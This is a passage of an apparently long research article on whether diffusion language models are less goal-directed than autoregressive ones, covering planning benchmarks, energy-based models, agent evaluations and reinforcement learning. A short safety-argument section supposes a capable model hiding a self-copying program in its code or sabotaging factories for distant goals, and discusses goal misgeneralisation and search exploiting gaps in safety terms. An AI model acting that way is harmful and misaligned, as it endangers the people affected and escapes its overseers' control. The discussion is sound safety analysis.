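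This argument is about what training should produce, and no experiment in the FAQ tests it. porby thinks there is about a 70% chance that some roughly goal-agnostic design can deliver strongly superhuman abilities in a usable form. The FAQ dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, and porby suspected that their fine-tuning departed only slightly from the ideal. That judgement is now out of date, since developers train reasoning models at length on whether the final answer is right, which much more closely resembles a distant reward. Having no preferences also doesn't make a system careful. A model that designs a powerful machine on request may overlook an irreversible side effect because it has no preference for checking.

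### The objective counts for more than the order

porby's main example of a useful goal-agnostic system is a large language model that generates text autoregressively. Yet the argument never relies on the tokens coming from left to right. It relies on broad data, on a penalty for each bad prediction, and on training inputs that come from real text. Masked diffusion shares all of these, and its loss equals the next-token loss averaged over every order.

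In the chess example, a masked model predicts a hidden move from the moves around it. A preference for losing pieces would make its predictions of ordinary chess worse, as it would for a left-to-right model. The point about easy text also applies, because the visible tokens in training come from the original passage, so guessing a convenient word now doesn't make later predictions easier. This protection would weaken if developers trained a model through several of its own denoising steps, because an early guess could then be rewarded for making later ones easier. DiffusionGemma's final reinforcement learning stage makes this possible.

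One of porby's warnings is that a network with a great deal of room between its input and output could develop goals there that have nothing to do with prediction. The FAQ's deliberately absurd example is a network containing a simulated world whose inhabitants work out each prediction and might one day guess what they are part of. This risk doesn't seem specific to diffusion. A diffusion model runs several passes before its text is final, but the standard masked loss scores each pass separately, so a pass can't drift far from prediction without a penalty. An autoregressive model that reasons for thousands of tokens also runs many passes before it answers.

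A masked model can also see text that comes after the tokens it is predicting. If a chess record ends with a win for White, the result is evidence that White's hidden moves were good, so an accurate model should predict stronger ones. Accurate prediction is enough to explain these moves, even though the model appears to be helping White win. An autoregressive model can learn to make the same inference when the result comes before the moves, as it does in the header of standard chess files.

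### Short episodes and distant consequences

A related argument for the safety of generative models explicitly covers diffusion. In this argument, GPT-3, diffusion image generators such as DALL-E 2, and generative adversarial networks (in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real data) share the objective of producing something that could have come from the training data. This objective is also episodic, which means that training scores only the current output, not what happens afterwards.

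Suppose a very capable model understands that hiding a self-copying program in its code would help it predict text next year, and that sabotaging pesticide factories would increase the number of insects. On this view, both facts have roughly no influence on its output, because neither has ever improved its score. The generative objective and the short episode are supposed to protect against attacks independently, the first because ordinary web text almost never contains a working attack, and the second because few attacks pay off within an episode of a few hours.

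This argument describes pretraining reasonably well for both kinds of language model, but it doesn't cover everything developers do afterwards. It assumes that nobody runs the model's output during training, but in reinforcement learning on programming tasks, developers run the model's code and reward the result.

One objection is that diffusion deserves separate treatment because denoising makes all the parts of a plan fit together. The consequences of events far in the future might therefore affect a strong diffusion planner's present output. This could make the planner more prone to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. On this view, an autoregressive model is less likely to have this problem, since it only has to predict the next element.

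The denoising objective doesn't seem to make a model more goal-directed, because it only trains the model to reproduce its training data within one short text. But denoising might make the model better at planning, and a planner that can represent distant consequences would do more damage if later training gave it a bad goal. No experiment yet shows that diffusion models misgeneralise goals more often than autoregressive models. Autoregressive training can also encourage planning, because predicting the next token well can require taking later tokens into account.

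### No step-by-step choice, no agent?

Spelled out, the intuition that denoising makes a model less of an agent runs as follows:

1. To pursue a goal, a system has to choose its actions one at a time.
2. An autoregressive model chooses its tokens one at a time, so it can pursue goals.
3. A diffusion language model settles its whole output together, so it makes no such choices.
4. Therefore a diffusion language model can't be an agent, or is at least less of one.

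The mistake in Premise 1 is to confuse carrying out a plan with making it. Someone who plans a whole journey before leaving home is pursuing a destination, even if the plan never changes on the way. Engineers have long steered robots by trajectory optimisation, which searches for a whole sequence of actions with the best total score. Behaviour is goal-directed when it keeps leading to the same outcome as circumstances change, and a system can achieve this whether it works out its actions in sequence or together.

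Premise 2 is true of the tokens, but the conclusion about goals doesn't follow. A program that copies out a telephone directory produces one character at a time without having any goals. porby's ideal predictor makes a new choice at every token and still has no preferences about the outside world.

Premise 3 doesn't fit existing diffusion language models. They settle on an answer over several steps, and in many of them early choices constrain later ones much as they do in an autoregressive model.

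Even if the first three premises held for a single answer, the conclusion would fail for a system built around the model. An agent program sends the model a description of the situation, carries out the action in its reply, and sends back the result. Each reply is one step in a longer series, which works the same way however the model composed the reply. The software, the instructions and the reward can supply the persistence that a single answer lacks.

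### When generating a trajectory is planning

The intuition is even less plausible if denoising can itself be planning. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) presents Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates movements for simulated robots. It represents a trajectory as a table of numbers, with one column for each moment giving the robot's state and action. Diffuser starts with random numbers and removes the noise from all the columns together. It is related to diffusion language models but isn't one, because it adds noise to numbers instead of masking tokens.

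Planning with Diffuser means sampling from an adjusted distribution:

$$\tilde p(y)\propto p(y)\,h(y)$$

Here $y$ is a whole trajectory, and $p(y)$ is its probability under the trained model. The factor $h(y)$ measures how well the trajectory meets some requirement, such as earning a high reward or ending in a particular place. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", so dividing the right-hand side by its total over all trajectories gives probabilities that add up to 1. The goal comes from $h$, while $p$ reflects which movements are realistic.

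If the requirement is a destination, the method works like infilling. The program writes the starting point into the first column and the destination into the last, restores them after every denoising step, and lets the model fill in the rest. Each step only makes neighbouring moments consistent with one another, but over many steps the influence of each end spreads until the two meet. Janner and colleagues call decision-making "anti-causal" because a choice made now depends on a desired state in the future.

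In the maze tests of Diffuser, the robot earns a reward only at the goal, which can be hundreds of moves away. A score of 100 matches a reference expert. The table gives average scores over three mazes.

| Method | Same goal every time | New goal in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 119.5 | 129.4 |
| IQL, which learns the value of actions from recorded data | 47.0 | 16.9 |
| MPPI, which searches over action sequences using the true physics | 16.2 | 21.5 |

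Diffuser's training data recorded a controller moving between randomly chosen places, so the data favoured no particular goal. Diffuser did not need retraining when the destination changed. In a separate demonstration, a version trained only on straight paths joined two of them into a V-shaped route. In block-stacking tasks, where 100 is a perfect score, a single trained Diffuser model scored 58.7 at building a tower, 45.6 at building one in a required order and 58.9 at rearranging blocks. The better of two rival methods scored 24.4, 0 and 0 on the same tasks.

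Diffuser on its own resembles porby's goal-agnostic predictor, because it has no built-in preference for any destination. Combining it with a fixed destination produces a system that reaches the same place from different starting points, which is goal-directed by any ordinary standard. It can also act step by step, as in the tasks with rewards, where the program carries out only the first action of each plan, observes the new state and plans again.

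These results show that a denoising model can plan, but not that it plans better than an autoregressive one. Janner and colleagues write that a planner can't predict states in temporal order, because the next state depends on the goal as well as on the past. But an autoregressive model can also take the goal into account if a designer puts the goal at the start of the sequence. In Janner and colleagues' tests of simulated running and hopping, Diffuser averaged 77.5, compared with 78.9 for the autoregressive Trajectory Transformer and 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, an autoregressive model that receives the desired total reward as an input.

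### What fixing the ending does

The same effect appears in text when a user fixes the last sentence and asks a diffusion language model to fill in what comes before it. Suppose a story begins with a hiker leaving a hut and has to end with "She reached the summit before noon." In the stories the model was trained on, 90% of hikers take the easy valley path and 10% take the ridge. Of the hikers on the valley path, 10% reach the summit before noon, compared with 90% of those on the ridge.

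Bayes' rule gives the probability of each route once the ending is known:

$$P(B\mid \text{ending})=\frac{P(B)\,P(\text{ending}\mid B)}{P(A)\,P(\text{ending}\mid A)+P(B)\,P(\text{ending}\mid B)}=\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9}=0.5$$

Fixing the ending raises the probability of route B from 10% to 50% because the ending is new evidence, not because the model's preferences have changed. A perfect predictor of hiking stories would give the same answer. If the user removes the ending, the probability falls back to 10%.

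A hiker who wanted to arrive before noon would always take route B, the ridge. The model chooses route A, the valley path, half the time because it treats the early arrival as a fact, and in half of the stories that end this way, the hiker took route A and got lucky. A reader who used the story as a plan could not count on the same luck. Following the model's choice of route would bring the reader to the summit on time in $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.9=50\%$ of cases, compared with 18% for ordinary hikers and 90% for someone who always takes route B.

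A developer can push the model further by giving the ending more weight:

$$P_w(\text{route})\propto P(\text{route})\times P(\text{ending}\mid\text{route})^w$$

| Weight $w$ | Probability of route B | Chance of success for someone who follows the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fixed ending) | 10% | 18% |
| 1 (fixed ending) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% |

As $w$ rises, the typical behaviour of hikers matters less and success matters more. Plain infilling corresponds to $w = 1$, which moves the output towards the outcome, but not as strongly as possible.

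### Searching for low energy

Energy-based models make this trade-off explicit. Such a model scores a whole output $y$ with a single number, its energy $E(y)$, and outputs with low energy are more probable:

$$p(y)=\frac{e^{-E(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}e^{-E(y')}$$

The total $Z$ runs over every possible output and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To generate something, a program can draw samples from this distribution or search for an output with as low an energy as possible. Energies can be added together, so a designer can combine one for realistic movements with another for reaching a destination and a third for avoiding obstacles. The energy in the hiking example has two terms, $-\ln P(\text{route})$ for how usual the route is and $-w\ln P(\text{ending}\mid\text{route})$ for how well it serves the ending. With $w=1$, both routes have an energy of about 2.41, so they are equally likely.

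Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known advocate of this approach. He argues that errors compound in autoregressive generation. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of $n$ tokens stays on course with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 1%, only about 0.7% of 500-token answers would stay on course. He prefers a system that searches over whole answers or plans, predicts their consequences and chooses the one with the lowest energy, spending more computation on harder problems. He also wants developers to write safety requirements into the energy, so that the search avoids plans that violate them.

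Autoregressive models recover from mistakes by noticing them and correcting them later in the text, which the compounding argument assumes is impossible. Their success on long proofs and programs shows that the argument's formula doesn't describe them well. Even if it did, plain masked diffusion would have the same problem, because it also can't change a token once it is set.

Scoring whole outputs also takes a lot of computation. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) contrasts two ways of computing the normalizing constant $Z$. An autoregressive model computes one sum over the vocabulary for each token, while a model that scores whole sequences needs a single sum over every possible sequence. For ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the autoregressive model computes ten sums of 50,000 terms, and the whole-sequence model needs one sum of about $10^{47}$ terms. Practical methods avoid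 the full sum by approximating it or by searching only part of the space.

Whether a search for low energy amounts to pursuing a goal depends on what the energy measures. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) uses low energy for both plausible observations and desirable outcomes. The search is planning if energy measures distance from a destination, but it yields typical text if energy measures only how unlike the training data a text is. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the second case, because it trains a language model to match the statistics of its complete outputs to those of real text, without any reward for success.

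How hard the system searches also matters, and LeCun and porby disagree about it. LeCun wants strong search and trusts designers to put the right terms in the energy function. porby expects strong optimisers to exploit whatever the designers leave out, and would rather fill the gaps in a request with a predictor's broad knowledge. Janner and colleagues describe a problem in robotics that supports porby's worry. Powerful optimisers exploit the errors of learned models, and their plans often look more like adversarial examples (inputs that fool a network) than good trajectories. A learned energy function with safety terms could have the same weakness, because the search would favour plans whose dangers the function fails to detect.

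Existing diffusion language models do little of this kind of search. Masked prediction treats each blank separately, so its energy is a sum of one term per hidden position, as Dai and Du explain for BERT. A standard denoising step therefore never scores the answer as a whole. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) describes earlier work that added such a score by giving each diffusion step an energy for the full sequence, which closed the gap to autoregressive models in perplexity. This energy was meant to make text prediction more accurate and did not give the model an outcome to pursue.

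### Autoregressive models have energies too

Autoregressive models can represent preferences over whole outputs as well. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, proved that any energy-based model over texts of limited length has an exact autoregressive equivalent, and the reverse. The conversion adds a term for the future to each next-token score:

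$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s,a),\qquad V(s,a)=\ln\sum_{b}e^{q(s\oplus a,\,b)}$$

$s$ is the text so far, $a$ is a possible next token, and $s\oplus a$ is the text with that token added. The local score $r(s,a)$ is the token's own contribution to the negative energy, and $V(s,a)$ is the combined value of everything that could follow. The sum runs over the possible tokens $b$ after $a$, and $V$ is zero once the text ends. The model turns the scores $q$ into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

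If the first token of the hiking story names the route, route A has a local score of $\ln 0.9\approx-0.11$. The extra term, the value of its future, is $\ln 0.1\approx-2.30$ because few of its continuations reach the summit in time. For route B, the two numbers are swapped. Both totals are about −2.41, so an autoregressive model with these scores picks each route half the time, exactly like the model that fills in the story around a fixed ending. The autoregressive model's choice of route therefore reflects the ending before any of the ending is written. A model could learn these scores by training on stories that all end before noon.

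This is why next-token prediction isn't short-sighted in principle. Blondel and colleagues checked the result on artificial languages small enough to calculate $Z$ exactly. They trained an autoregressive transformer with causal attention and an energy-based one that could attend in both directions. The two reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training.

The equivalence also covers preferences that come from reward. Reinforcement learning after pretraining usually balances a reward against a penalty for departing from the original model. The ideal result is an energy-based model:

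$$p^\star(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

In this formula, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $R(y)$ is the reward for a whole answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has the same form as Diffuser's product of realism and goal. If the reward is $\ln P(\text{ending}\mid\text{route})$, then $1/\lambda$ corresponds to the weight $w$ in the hiking table, and a weaker penalty moves the model from predicting towards pursuing. Developers can use this target to train either kind of language model, so the choice of reward can matter more for the model's goals than the choice between denoising and writing from left to right.

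We can infer less from the proof about what real networks learn. The work needed to convert an autoregressive model into an energy-based one grows linearly with the length of the text, but the work needed for an exact conversion in the other direction grows exponentially. An autoregressive model has to estimate the value of all possible futures from the text so far, while a bidirectional model can read an ending that is already there. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't account for the difficulty of learning these values. Denoising could therefore make some kinds of looking ahead easier in practice, even though it adds no goal.

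## Do diffusion language models plan ahead and act well as agents?

Diffusion language models can solve hard planning puzzles when trained on those puzzles. The first ones tested as agents did badly, but some later ones, trained for agent tasks, did nearly as well as autoregressive models of similar size.

The experiments measure three different abilities:

- **Having the answer early.** The model's predictions already contain the final answer while most of the text is still masked. This is very weak evidence of goal-directedness, because a good guess doesn't involve pursuing anything.
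- **Searching over future steps.** The model chooses its first step according to where it leads. This is moderate evidence, because a system needs some such ability to reach distant outcomes, but a predictor without goals can have it too.
- **Pursuing a task with tools.** An agent program keeps asking the model for its next action until the task is finished. This is the most direct evidence, because the agent has to keep working towards one outcome as circumstances change. But the task comes from the prompt, so success shows only that the model can pursue a goal someone gives it.

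### Answers that appear before the reasoning

*Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recorded LLaDA 8B's predictions at every denoising step, including those the sampler discarded, as it answered GSM8K and MMLU questions. For questions the model eventually got right, the paper identified the first step at which the most likely tokens matched the correct answer. The table gives the results for GSM8K.

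| Set-up | Correct answer present after a quarter of the steps | After half |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most confident tokens, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" added as a suffix | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Keep random tokens, one block of 256 | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The paper's headline figure of 97% comes from the random schedule, which is a poor way to run LLaDA. In a related test with shorter answers, the random schedule scored 63.8%, compared with 71.3% for keeping the most confident tokens. It also fixes tokens throughout the text, so it may already have fixed part of the answer by the halfway point. Generating in blocks of 32 tokens prevents this when the answer comes at the end. Since the two set-ups differ in both block length and schedule, we can't tell how much each contributes.

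The figures exclude questions that LLaDA got wrong, so they also leave out any wrong answers that appeared early and don't show how far to trust an early answer. To test this, Li and colleagues built Prophet, a sampler that stops when the model's first choice of answer scores clearly higher than its second, then fills in all the remaining tokens at once. On GSM8K, Prophet scored 77.9% with about 160 steps, compared with 77.1% for the full 256. Stopping every answer after 64 steps gave only 58.8%.

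The answer tokens also changed less often than the reasoning tokens and usually stabilised sooner. This suggests LLaDA often has a usable answer before its explanation has stabilised. However, the study did not compare LLaDA with an autoregressive model, which can also guess the answer to an easy problem before writing any reasoning.

Settling early doesn't make a model good at planning either. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, LLaDA solved 15.3% of problems and Dream 14.6%. Prophet left both scores unchanged while using less than half the steps, so the models' answers settled early even though most were wrong.

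### Number puzzles and Sudoku

The best-known evidence that denoising helps with planning predates LLaDA. In *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), Ye, Gao and colleagues trained small diffusion and autoregressive models, each on a single type of puzzle. In the simplest task, the model received the connections of a small graph in shuffled order and had to write the path from a start to a goal. The graph had a fork where only one branch led to the goal, so the model had to look ahead to choose the right one.

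With about 6 million parameters and 50,000 training examples, the diffusion model solved every case. The autoregressive model succeeded only when it had to look no more than one step ahead, and otherwise did barely better than guessing. Left-to-right training makes the model predict the token at the fork without seeing any of the path beyond it, while masked training makes it predict the same token many times with different parts of the path visible. Some of these predictions are easy, and what the model learns from them helps with the hard ones.

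Larger autoregressive models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, still failed when trained on the same amount of data. But LLaMA 7B, which was pretrained on ordinary text, solved every case after fine-tuning. Autoregressive models can therefore learn the task, but with difficulty.

In Countdown, a model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target. For example, it can turn 97, 38, 3 and 17 into 14 by writing 97 − 38 = 59, then 59 − 17 = 42, then 42 ÷ 3 = 14. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

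| Model | Parameters | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, trained from scratch | 85 million | 95.9 | 45.8 | 5.1 |
| LLaMA, autoregressive, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 96.5 | 51.1 | 7.4 |
| D3PM, an earlier diffusion method | 85 million | 99.4 | 83.1 | 27.6 |
| The team's diffusion method, with more weight on hard tokens | 85 million | 99.5 | 91.5 | 46.6 |

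Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and a target of 87, the autoregressive model wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, then 11 + 64 = 87. The first two equations are correct, but they leave 11 and 64, which can't be combined to make 87, so the model could reach the target only by getting the last equation wrong. On the four-number problems, 48.9% of its third equations contained an arithmetic error, compared with 0.2% of its first ones.

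The diffusion model still solved 75% of the four-number problems with a single denoising step, which leaves no chance to revise. Most of its advantage therefore came from what it learned in training. On Sudoku, a diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved every test puzzle, while LLaMA 13B solved 32.9%.

In most of these comparisons, the autoregressive models had to write the solution straight away, without trying out possibilities first, so the results are a poor guide to how today's reasoning models would perform. In Ye and colleagues' comparison on a related puzzle, the Game of 24, GPT-4 scored 4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 74% with a program that made it explore and evaluate several branches. The second score is close to the diffusion model's 76%, but reaching it took much more computation.

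Later results make the advantage look less general. *LaDiR* (2025), which applies diffusion to a language model's internal representations, used fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and LLaDA as baselines for Countdown. Its method beat LLaMA by more than 25% on four-number problems and LLaDA by more than 20%, which suggests that LLaDA was only slightly ahead of LLaMA. *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) still uses the 2024 training problems and finds that refining complete drafts works well for this kind of arithmetic. It accepts a solution only if every equation is valid, so a solution with a forced last line fails.

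Performance on planning tasks depends heavily on training. On one set of Sudoku puzzles, Dream scored 89% and LLaDA 35%, although both are masked diffusion models. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, DiffusionGemma solved no Sudoku puzzles before fine-tuning on them and 84.4% afterwards. Fine-tuning also reduced the average number of denoising steps from about 41 to 11.

A model that produces a correct Sudoku grid has not necessarily searched for it. A conventional solver searches by trying a number, following the consequences and going back if it reaches a contradiction. *DiBS* (2026) speeds up this search by using a diffusion model to rank the numbers that an exact solver should try next, but the solver still carries out the search.

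### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder test of looking ahead, because a good move depends on how the opponent replies. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffuSearch, a 7-million-parameter model that denoises a short line of play. Given a position, it predicts its own move, the resulting position, the opponent's reply and so on, up to four moves. It then plays only the first move. The training moves came from Stockfish, a very strong chess engine.

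The team compared it with a model of the same architecture that predicts only the next move. They also tested that model with tree search, in which a program tries continuations and a second network evaluates the resulting positions. All three learned from the same 10,000 games.

| Player | Elo rating | Puzzles solved | Moves matching Stockfish's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move only | 1075 | 4.0% | 22.1% |
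| Next move with tree search | 1186 | 6.9% | 27.3% |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 39.5% | 41.3% |

DiffuSearch is rated 542 points higher than the tree-search player, so it should take about 96% of the points in games between them. Both are weak compared with Stockfish, which was rated 2689 in the same tournament.

Ye and colleagues call this "implicit search", but their own tests raise doubts about the name. They trained further versions with different futures, always using Stockfish's choice for the first move:

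| Future in the training data | Moves matching Stockfish's |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Stockfish's moves without the positions | 15.1% |
| Random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

Random replies worked almost as well as strong ones for DiffuSearch, provided that the positions followed from them. A search for the best move should benefit greatly from seeing strong replies, so DiffuSearch may have improved mainly by learning how moves change the board, and less by comparing possible plans. Its later predicted moves were also unreliable, and half of its fourth moves were illegal. Adding attention layers helped much more than adding denoising steps, so it seems to do most of its looking ahead within a single pass.

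An autoregressive model trained on the same lines of play matched Stockfish's move only 27.4% of the time, but it had to write its move before the continuation that followed. A fairer comparison would let it write out possible continuations first, as a reasoning model does. The diffusion model also trained for up to 200 passes through the data because it learned slowly, while the other models trained until they stopped improving.

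DiffuSearch plays to win because it learned from Stockfish's moves, so its play doesn't necessarily reflect a goal of its own. The same is true of the imitated chess players that porby describes.

### What denoising can compute in principle

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) works out which problems masked diffusion models can solve in theory and how many steps they need. It compares them with chain of thought, in which an autoregressive model writes its reasoning one token at a time.

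Suppose someone moves five cups around according to a list of $N$ instructions, and we want to know where each cup ends up. A chain of thought can follow the instructions in order, which takes about $N$ steps. A masked diffusion model can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on:

$$N\to \frac{N}{2}\to \frac{N}{4}\to\dots\to 1$$

This takes about $\log_2 N$ rounds, or 10 rounds for 1,024 instructions. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no chain of thought whose length grows only with $\log N$ can solve every problem of this kind.

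Other problems don't divide up this way. Linear programming (maximizing or minimizing a linear formula under linear constraints) has no general parallel shortcut if another widely believed conjecture is true. A masked diffusion model can still solve such problems by imitating a chain of thought, but it loses its speed advantage. To imitate $T$ steps of reasoning about an input of length $N$, the paper's construction needs $T+(N+T)^2$ positions, mainly because attention in both directions makes it harder to imitate left-to-right processing. Svete and Sabharwal expect autoregressive models to handle these problems more efficiently.

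They also show why the order of denoising matters. If the sampler picks positions at random, it will sometimes pick the final answer first. A model that predicts every masked position perfectly must then work out the answer directly from the question, so it can solve only problems simple enough for a single pass. A sampler that picks easy positions first avoids this limit, because the model can write down intermediate results and use them later.

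These proofs show what a model could compute with suitable weights, but training may never find those weights. They also assume that the model can change tokens it has already filled in or has extra space for intermediate steps. Agent tasks are also sequential in a way the theory leaves out, because an agent can't see the result of an action until it has taken it.

### The first agent tests

*The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, early 2026) tested four diffusion language models as agents in three simulated environments: AlfWorld (134 household tasks), ScienceWorld (90 science experiments) and BabyAI (112 tasks of moving around a grid and handling objects). In each of up to 30 turns, the model wrote a thought and an action, and the environment returned the result.

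They also used BFCL-v3, with 758 examples, to test whether the models call software functions with the right arguments. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Type | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | BFCL-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | autoregressive | 76.1 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 57.8 |
| Ministral 8B | autoregressive | 45.5 | 13.3 | 36.6 | 39.5 |
| LLaDA 8B | diffusion | 5.2 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 19.4 |
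| Dream 7B | diffusion | 0.7 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 13.6 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | diffusion | 3.3 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 15.0 |
| dLLM-Var 8B | diffusion | 0.7 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 28.0 |

In the simulated environments, the diffusion models often got stuck in retry loops, repeating the same action at least three times in a row. In the function-calling test, they often wrote calls in malformed JSON, although LLaDA more often left out arguments or values. None of the diffusion models completed any task that needed several rounds of calls, though Qwen completed only 12.5% of these and Ministral 4%. The overall BFCL-v3 scores overstate some models' ability. Fast-dLLM v2 scored 99% on requests that needed no function call because the test counted its faulty calls as no call.

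Software that repaired the format of the calls didn't help much, as 86% of the outputs still failed. The diffusion models did better in supporting roles. When Qwen ran the agent, the average success rate across the three environments was 40.5% with LLaDA summarising the agent's history and 34.9% with Qwen summarising it. But when Ministral ran the agent, LLaDA's summaries were slightly worse than Ministral's own.

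Lu and colleagues blame parallel denoising, which they think makes each decision depend less on the previous one. Their results don't isolate this cause. Qwen and Ministral are both autoregressive, yet they differ by 30 points on AlfWorld, so training alone can produce large gaps. Dream also derives from a model older than Qwen3, and LLaDA had less pretraining text and no reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train any of the models for agent tasks.

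### Why low scores don't show an absence of goals

A low score shows that a model couldn't do the task with the prompt, sampler and training it had, not what it would pursue if it were more capable. For example, an action written as malformed JSON has no effect, even if the model chose it well.

Retry loops are more relevant, because a goal-directed system should try something else when an action keeps failing. The diffusion agents were less goal-directed than Qwen if judged only by their behaviour in these tests. But a model can repeat itself because it fails to interpret the feedback or generate an alternative, even if its outputs otherwise favour finishing the task. Changing Fast-dLLM v2's sampler but not its weights raised its AlfWorld score from 3.3% to 10.4%, which suggests that part of the problem was how the model produced its actions.

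Better evidence would come from a model that can do each part of a task when asked to do it separately, understands that the parts belong together, and still doesn't work towards the outcome. None of these agent evaluations tests for this.

High scores don't settle the question either, since a goal-agnostic model could also carry out the tasks in its prompt. Developers also can't rely on poor agent performance for lasting safety, because further training can improve it.

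### Training diffusion models as agents

Later in 2026, researchers began to train diffusion models for agent work. In *DLLM-Searcher*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues started with a block-based diffusion model that often got the format of its search requests wrong. They first trained it on successful searches by a stronger model, then had it attempt each question twice and trained it to prefer the attempt that reached the right answer. They report results comparable to those of autoregressive search agents such as R1-Searcher on four sets of questions that require several linked facts.

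They also used the model's ability to denoise in any order. Their sampler places the markers for a search request near the end of a block and favours the positions between them, so the model writes the request before it finishes reasoning. It can then continue reasoning while the search runs, which made the agent about 15% faster. This is another reason not to assume that the model makes decisions in the order they appear in the text.

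In *DLLM Agent*, Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison between two 7-billion-parameter models from Huawei's openPangu family, one autoregressive and one diffusion. They trained both on the same records of agents at work, gave them the same tools, and tested them on 110 questions from BrowseComp-zh, a Chinese-language benchmark that requires extensive web browsing.

| | Autoregressive agent | Diffusion agent |
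|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Average tool calls | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Average turns, out of 15 allowed | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Attempts with an explicit overall plan | 38% | 62% |
| Attempts with an invalid action | 1.9% | 6.4% |

The diffusion agent was also more than 30% faster. Zhen and colleagues conclude that denoising leads to earlier and more coordinated planning. The higher rate of written plans fits this conclusion, but it doesn't show that the agent followed them. The autoregressive agent nearly always reached the turn limit, so we don't know how many turns it would have taken without one.

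Each agent answered only 17 questions correctly, which is too few to support the paper's further claim that diffusion is better at combining several constraints and autoregression is better at following a chain of facts. The models also differed in their training. The diffusion model had extra training to turn it into a diffusion model, and its agent training combined the denoising loss with a next-token loss. The study does show that a diffusion model can match a similar autoregressive one on a long task, though both had low success rates.

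DiffusionGemma can generate text by denoising or left to right, and comparing these two modes avoids more of these confounds. Its developers tested both on Tau2, in which an agent handles customer requests for a shop, an airline and a phone company.

| Model and mode | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | 85.5 | 76.0 | 43.0 | 68.2 |
| DiffusionGemma, left to right, with reasoning | 75.4 | 72.0 | 33.8 | 60.4 |
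| DiffusionGemma, denoising, with reasoning | 71.5 | 69.0 | 28.1 | 56.2 |
| DiffusionGemma, denoising, without reasoning | 57.5 | 49.0 | 32.0 | 46.2 |

With reasoning on, DiffusionGemma's denoising mode scores 12 points below Gemma 4 on average. About 8 of those points remain when DiffusionGemma writes from left to right, so they come from its conversion and later training. The other 4 appear when it switches to denoising, though they may partly reflect the final training stage, which rewarded denoised answers. Turning off reasoning lowers the average score by 10 points, more than twice the drop from switching to denoising, although the telecom score rises slightly.

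## What does reinforcement learning change in a diffusion language model?

Reinforcement learning makes a diffusion language model much better at tasks whose answers a program can check. With one 2026 method, LLaDA's score on three-number Countdown puzzles rose from 24% to 80%. Reinforcement learning trains the model to choose tokens that lead to a high-scoring answer, rather than tokens that match an existing text, as in pretraining.

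Reinforcement learning changes autoregressive models in the same way, but it is harder to carry out in diffusion models because nobody can calculate exactly how likely the model was to write a particular answer.

### Why training needs the probability of an answer

Suppose a model answers prompt $c$ with text $y$ with probability $p_\theta(y\mid c)$, and a program gives that answer a reward $R(y)$. Policy-gradient methods change the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest:

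$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid c)\,R(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid c)\big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction of steepest increase. The right-hand side is an average over answers the model writes, so a developer can estimate it by sampling a few answers and scoring them, then update the model to make the good ones more likely. The reward can come from any scoring program, but the method needs $\log p_\theta(y\mid c)$, the log-probability of each whole answer.

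An autoregressive model can compute the probability of an answer in one pass, using the chain rule to multiply the probabilities of successive tokens. A masked diffusion model can reach the same answer by filling in its tokens in many different orders, so the true probability is a sum over all those orders. Ten tokens filled in one at a time allow 3,628,800 orders, and a typical answer has hundreds of tokens.

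Developers can get around this by using the pretraining loss. With its sign reversed, the loss is a lower bound on the log-probability of a text. They can estimate this bound by masking random parts of the answer and measuring how well the model restores them. LLaDA's developers averaged 128 random maskings for each estimate. That is practical when scoring a fixed test, but training would require keeping the intermediate results of more than a hundred passes in memory for every answer.

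### d1: one pass instead of a hundred

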